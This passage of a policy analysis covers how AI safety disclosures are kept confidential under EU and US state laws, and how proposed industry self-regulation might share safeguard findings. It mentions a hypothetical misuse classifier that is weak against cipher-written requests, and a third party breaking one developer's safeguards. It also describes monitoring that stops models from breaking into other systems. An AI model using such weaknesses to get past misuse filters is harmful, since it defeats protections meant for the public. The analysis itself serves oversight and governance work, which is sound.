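Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain through their work. It specifically covers trade secrets and source code, with exceptions for cases such as whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing. Officials may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

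### One classifier in four documents

The invented biological-weapons classifier from earlier, with its 95% catch rate and threshold of 0.80, can show how these rules would work. Suppose that it also has a known weakness with requests written in cipher, and that the developer has put all of this in its full Californian framework. The entries below are one plausible reading of the two sets of rules:

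| Fact | California, public | California, full version | EU, public summary | EU, AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier screens conversations | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Probe, larger classifier, reviewers | "Design details redacted: trade secret" | Stated | "Several layers of review" | Stated |
| Catches 95% | Stated | Stated | "Performed well in testing" | Stated, with sample tests |
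| Weak against ciphers | "One limitation redacted: public safety" | Stated | Left out, unmarked | Stated |
| Threshold of 0.80 | "One setting redacted: cybersecurity" | Stated | Left out, unmarked | Available on request |

The Californian public version is more informative in this example only because the developer wrote a detailed framework. The law requires the developer to describe its approach, but not to give a catch rate or a threshold. The developer could have written only "we use classifiers to detect dangerous requests", and it would then have had no redactions to mark or explain.

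The full Californian version might never leave the company. In Illinois, an auditor would read the full version but might not be allowed to take notes. The AI Office would know about the cipher problem by the time the model went on sale, and could ask when the developer expected to fix it.

### Redaction in practice

The redactions that outsiders have reviewed in 2026 seem fairly limited. METR, for example, read the five passages withheld from Anthropic's report on automated AI research. Anthropic's stated reasons for removing passages from its public safety roadmap closely resemble the legal grounds for redaction.

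These examples are weak evidence of how other developers use redaction, since Anthropic has been unusually willing to let an outsider check its work. They also don't show how much text is missing, because five passages could be five sentences or five pages. Developers could easily give the length of each cut, but the state laws require them to describe only its character and justification.

Counting redactions would also miss much of what developers withhold. When Anthropic described the amount of computing its classifiers use as "moderate" instead of giving a figure, there was no redaction to count. Laws that require summaries encourage this kind of omission, because writing a vague sentence is easier than justifying a redaction.

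California's SB 53 requires developers to acknowledge every redaction in the documents they publish to comply with it. METR's study of four developers used a weaker rule, under which METR did not have to mention every removal. That may have been a reasonable concession to get competitors to take part.

### Sharing and the state of the art

None of the Code's detailed measures requires developers to share good practice with each other. Its introductory recitals mention the advantages of sharing methods for testing models, and note that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about reducing risks.

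The Code nevertheless expects developers to keep up with each other. It defines "best practice" as whatever these developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. It sets the "state of the art" higher, at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

A secret method can hardly be best practice under the Code, because other developers cannot accept a method they don't know about. It could still be state of the art, because the definition of that term doesn't require anyone else to know about it. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models and estimating risks. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", but the recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A developer could therefore fall short of a standard set by methods it has no way of knowing about.

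### Using one developer's method to judge another

The AI Office is the regulator most likely to face this problem, because it should receive full reports from every developer that follows the Code. Suppose three reports describe classifiers that catch more than 90% of dangerous requests on similar tests, and a fourth describes one that catches 60%. Article 78 would not let officials send the fourth developer a competitor's design, but it does not clearly stop them from concluding from the other reports that 60% is poor.

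The AI Office would still have to explain its decisions, because the AI Act gives developers the right to know the grounds for a decision against them and to respond. If the office said only that a competitor does better and that it couldn't reveal how, the developer would find it hard to respond, and the decision would probably be hard to defend in court. A decision would be easier to defend if the office set a required result, as Britain's noise code did. The duty to delete data might also limit how long officials could keep old reports for comparison.

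American trade secret law treats a regulator more leniently than a competitor. Misappropriation includes using or disclosing a secret without consent when the user has a duty to limit its use, but the federal statute does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by federal or state government bodies. An Illinois auditor is a private firm, so it lacks that exemption. If it learned a method from one developer in confidence and then taught it to the next, the first developer could sue. The auditor would face much less legal risk if it only recognised that the second developer's controls were weaker than usual.

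The Constitution may limit a regulator even when trade secret law does not. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the Environmental Protection Agency consider one company's safety data when assessing a competitor's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets in such data could be property. If the government had promised confidentiality when it received the data, using them to benefit a competitor could require compensation. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law openly allowed this use.

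New York's new office should therefore decide how it may use developers' frameworks before it starts collecting them. If its rules explicitly allow it to draw on one developer's safeguards when judging another's, developers who submit frameworks after that will have fair notice. A developer would also have a weaker claim than Monsanto did if the office used that developer's safeguards only to raise its expectations of others, because competitors would not get the method or be excused from doing their own tests.

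New York and Illinois will also pass on what they learn through annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. These will include anonymised information about serious incidents and anything else the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's annual reports, due from 2027, will cover only incidents. In principle, the New York and Illinois reports could describe a level of protection that several developers had reached, as long as they did not reveal trade secrets or weaken anyone's security.

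These agencies will find it as hard to keep companies anonymous as HSE would, because there are so few of them. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reports that the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected its rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The unit will need staff with the technical skill to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same safeguard.

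## The planned AI standards body and the White House accord

In September 2026, American AI companies were working on two plans that would leave most safety checks to the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that promised outside audits. Auditors could see the details that state disclosure laws let developers redact, but it is undecided who else would learn from their findings.

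### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

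The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Chinese-language article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

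Late in September, The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Li describes four tasks for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could do the most to create a benchmark. For example, if several developers have promised "robust" protection against biological misuse, the Authority could define what catch rate on a common test counts as robust.

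The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group had also not settled membership or the definition of a frontier model. It did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first assessments, although the Authority's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The three founders would therefore help decide which of their competitors had to be tested.

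In early December, the end-of-year target was a few weeks away. The Authority may get some official backing. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It is undecided whether that organisation would be the Authority.

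### How FINRA combines public rules with private examinations

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. When FINRA proposes a new rule, the SEC publishes it for comment and usually has to approve it. Anyone can read the finished rules online.

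FINRA's examiners can demand a firm's internal records and question its staff. FINRA does not publish their reports on individual firms, but each year it summarizes the common failings and "effective practices" it has seen, without naming the firms. These practices are not binding, but a firm that lacks one learns that others have found it workable. When FINRA formally punishes a firm, it normally publishes the firm's name, the penalty and what went wrong.

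FINRA's rule on money laundering is the closest parallel to a misuse safeguard. It requires each firm to have a programme that can reasonably be expected to detect suspicious transactions, and to have someone independent test it. The rule does not set how large or frequent transfers must be to trigger an alert in a firm's software. Firms keep those settings private because a criminal who knew them could stay just below the limit, just as an attacker could stay below a classifier's threshold.

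The rule's weakness is that the word "reasonably" gives an engineer very little guidance. Brokers learn what it means partly from published penalties, which often describe what a firm's monitoring missed. If an AI standards body kept its penalties secret, developers would lose this source of guidance. The body would also find it harder than FINRA to write summaries that keep a firm anonymous, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an AI body would have far fewer.

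Without government oversight, the Authority would lack FINRA's legally required membership and would have less protection from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision shielded certain restrictions on the sale of investment funds, including some imposed by FINRA's predecessor, from antitrust law.

The exchange in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) lacked that protection. It had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer who was not a member, and it refused to tell him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by acting without notice, an explanation or a hearing. If the Authority penalised a developer because competitors' confidential safeguards were better, it would have the same trouble explaining its decision as the EU's AI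 Office.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the chip maker Nvidia.

Only four of the accord's six signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI, a non-member whose safeguards FAR.AI had broken with few resources, signed the accord, but Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not.

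Each company committed to four layers of control. First, it monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical weapons, and stops them from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

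The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable with the White House task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
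| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates are soon, especially compared with Illinois, where compulsory audits start in 2028. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a developer could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later.

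### What the auditors would measure

The wording of the accord limits what an audit can show. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", but does not specify who decides what the controls are intended to do.

Suppose one developer designs its biological-weapons classifier to catch 60% of dangerous requests, and it catches 61%. Another aims for 95% and achieves 93%. Only the first classifier is operating as intended, although the second lets through far fewer dangerous requests. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

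The January deadline for "minimum internal standards" could help if the companies adopted the same minimum. They could do so at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to establish standards and best practices. However, the word "internal" suggests that each company may set its own minimum, and it is undecided whether they will compare or publish the results.

The Authority could supply the common standard that the accord lacks and a way to judge the auditors. However, the companies are due to hire their auditors before the Authority is likely to have certified any.

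### Who would learn from an audit

FINRA has clear answers to most questions about confidentiality, while the two AI plans have very few:

| Question | FINRA | Planned Authority | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees a company's methods? | FINRA's examiners, under SEC supervision | Undecided, though outside testers and auditors would probably see some | Its internal team and auditor; the board committee receives reports |
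| Does the public see the findings? | Common failings without names, and formal punishments with names | Undecided | Undecided |
| Do competitors learn about good methods? | Yes, in general terms | Undecided | Undecided, though the companies will discuss best practices |
| What happens to a company that falls short? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Undecided | No announced penalty |

It is also undecided whether the task force will receive the auditors' reports. If it did, it would be the first American government body to compare the safeguards of all six companies. Developers would then want to know whether the reports were exempt from freedom of information requests and whether officials could use one company's methods to judge another's.

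Auditors could pass some lessons between developers even if nobody published anything. Few firms can test a frontier model's safeguards, so one firm might well audit several signatories. Like an auditor in Illinois, it could tell a company that its monitoring was unusually weak, but could not safely reveal a competitor's design. The companies could relax this limit by agreeing in advance which kinds of findings a shared auditor may disclose.

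The companies' meetings on best practices carry the usual antitrust risk. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was suspicious of an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. His involvement may reassure the companies a little about the FTC, but not about private lawsuits.

### What could happen to a developer that falls short

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The most direct pressure would come from the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. The pressure a committee can apply depends on the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who pushed him too hard could lose their seats.

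The task force has taken a sterner tone than the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". How it would respond to a company that ignored the warning is undecided.

A company could also suffer indirectly. On the same day that the companies agreed to the deadlines, the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. A developer that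 promised to hire an auditor and never did would probably look worse than one that kept its promise. This would matter only if prosecutors already suspected a crime, so it is a weak reason to improve a safeguard that is merely below average.

### How close the plans come to INPO

Like INPO, the nuclear industry's peer review body, the accord brings outside criticism to the company's board. But INPO uses the same objectives for every plant, and its teams include staff from other power companies. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and nothing in the four layers would let a developer's engineers inspect a competitor or its chief executive see how the company ranks.

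The planned Authority could come closer to INPO's model, because it would set common standards and might do its own testing. It would also need a way to tell its members how they compared with each other, and someone with influence over those that did badly. INPO's members had to worry about a powerful regulator and an insurer that read their reports. AI developers could give their insurers similar access without a new law and without publishing the reports.

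Borrowing engineers from competitors would be harder, because an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks studying Anthropic's classifiers would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. The Authority could instead employ its own inspectors, as FINRA does, and borrow engineers only to write standards and review anonymised findings. This would protect trade secrets better, but much of the value of INPO's visits comes from engineers seeing how their counterparts at another company do the same job, and that would be lost.

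### Critics and supporters of self-regulation

Some critics fear that large developers would use safety standards against smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Li reports a similar worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. These critics have a reasonable point about membership, and the Authority could partly address it by publishing its draft standards for comment, as the SEC does with FINRA's.

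Others doubt that private bodies can do the job at all. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, because developers make the decisions while the public suffers the consequences. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

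Supporters reply that the accord is only a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and the text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Neither remark explains why companies would keep a promise that became expensive. Supporters have a better argument, which is that the alternatives are moving slowly. Trump opposes strict regulation, and Congress has not passed any of the main AI safety bills. In the meantime, developers can hire auditors, who may find faults that the companies missed.

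Zuckerberg also said the accord should give Americans confidence that the technology works as companies intend (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That will be difficult if only directors see the results. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies could at least publish each auditor's name, what it was allowed to examine, when it finished and how many of its criticisms remained unresolved.
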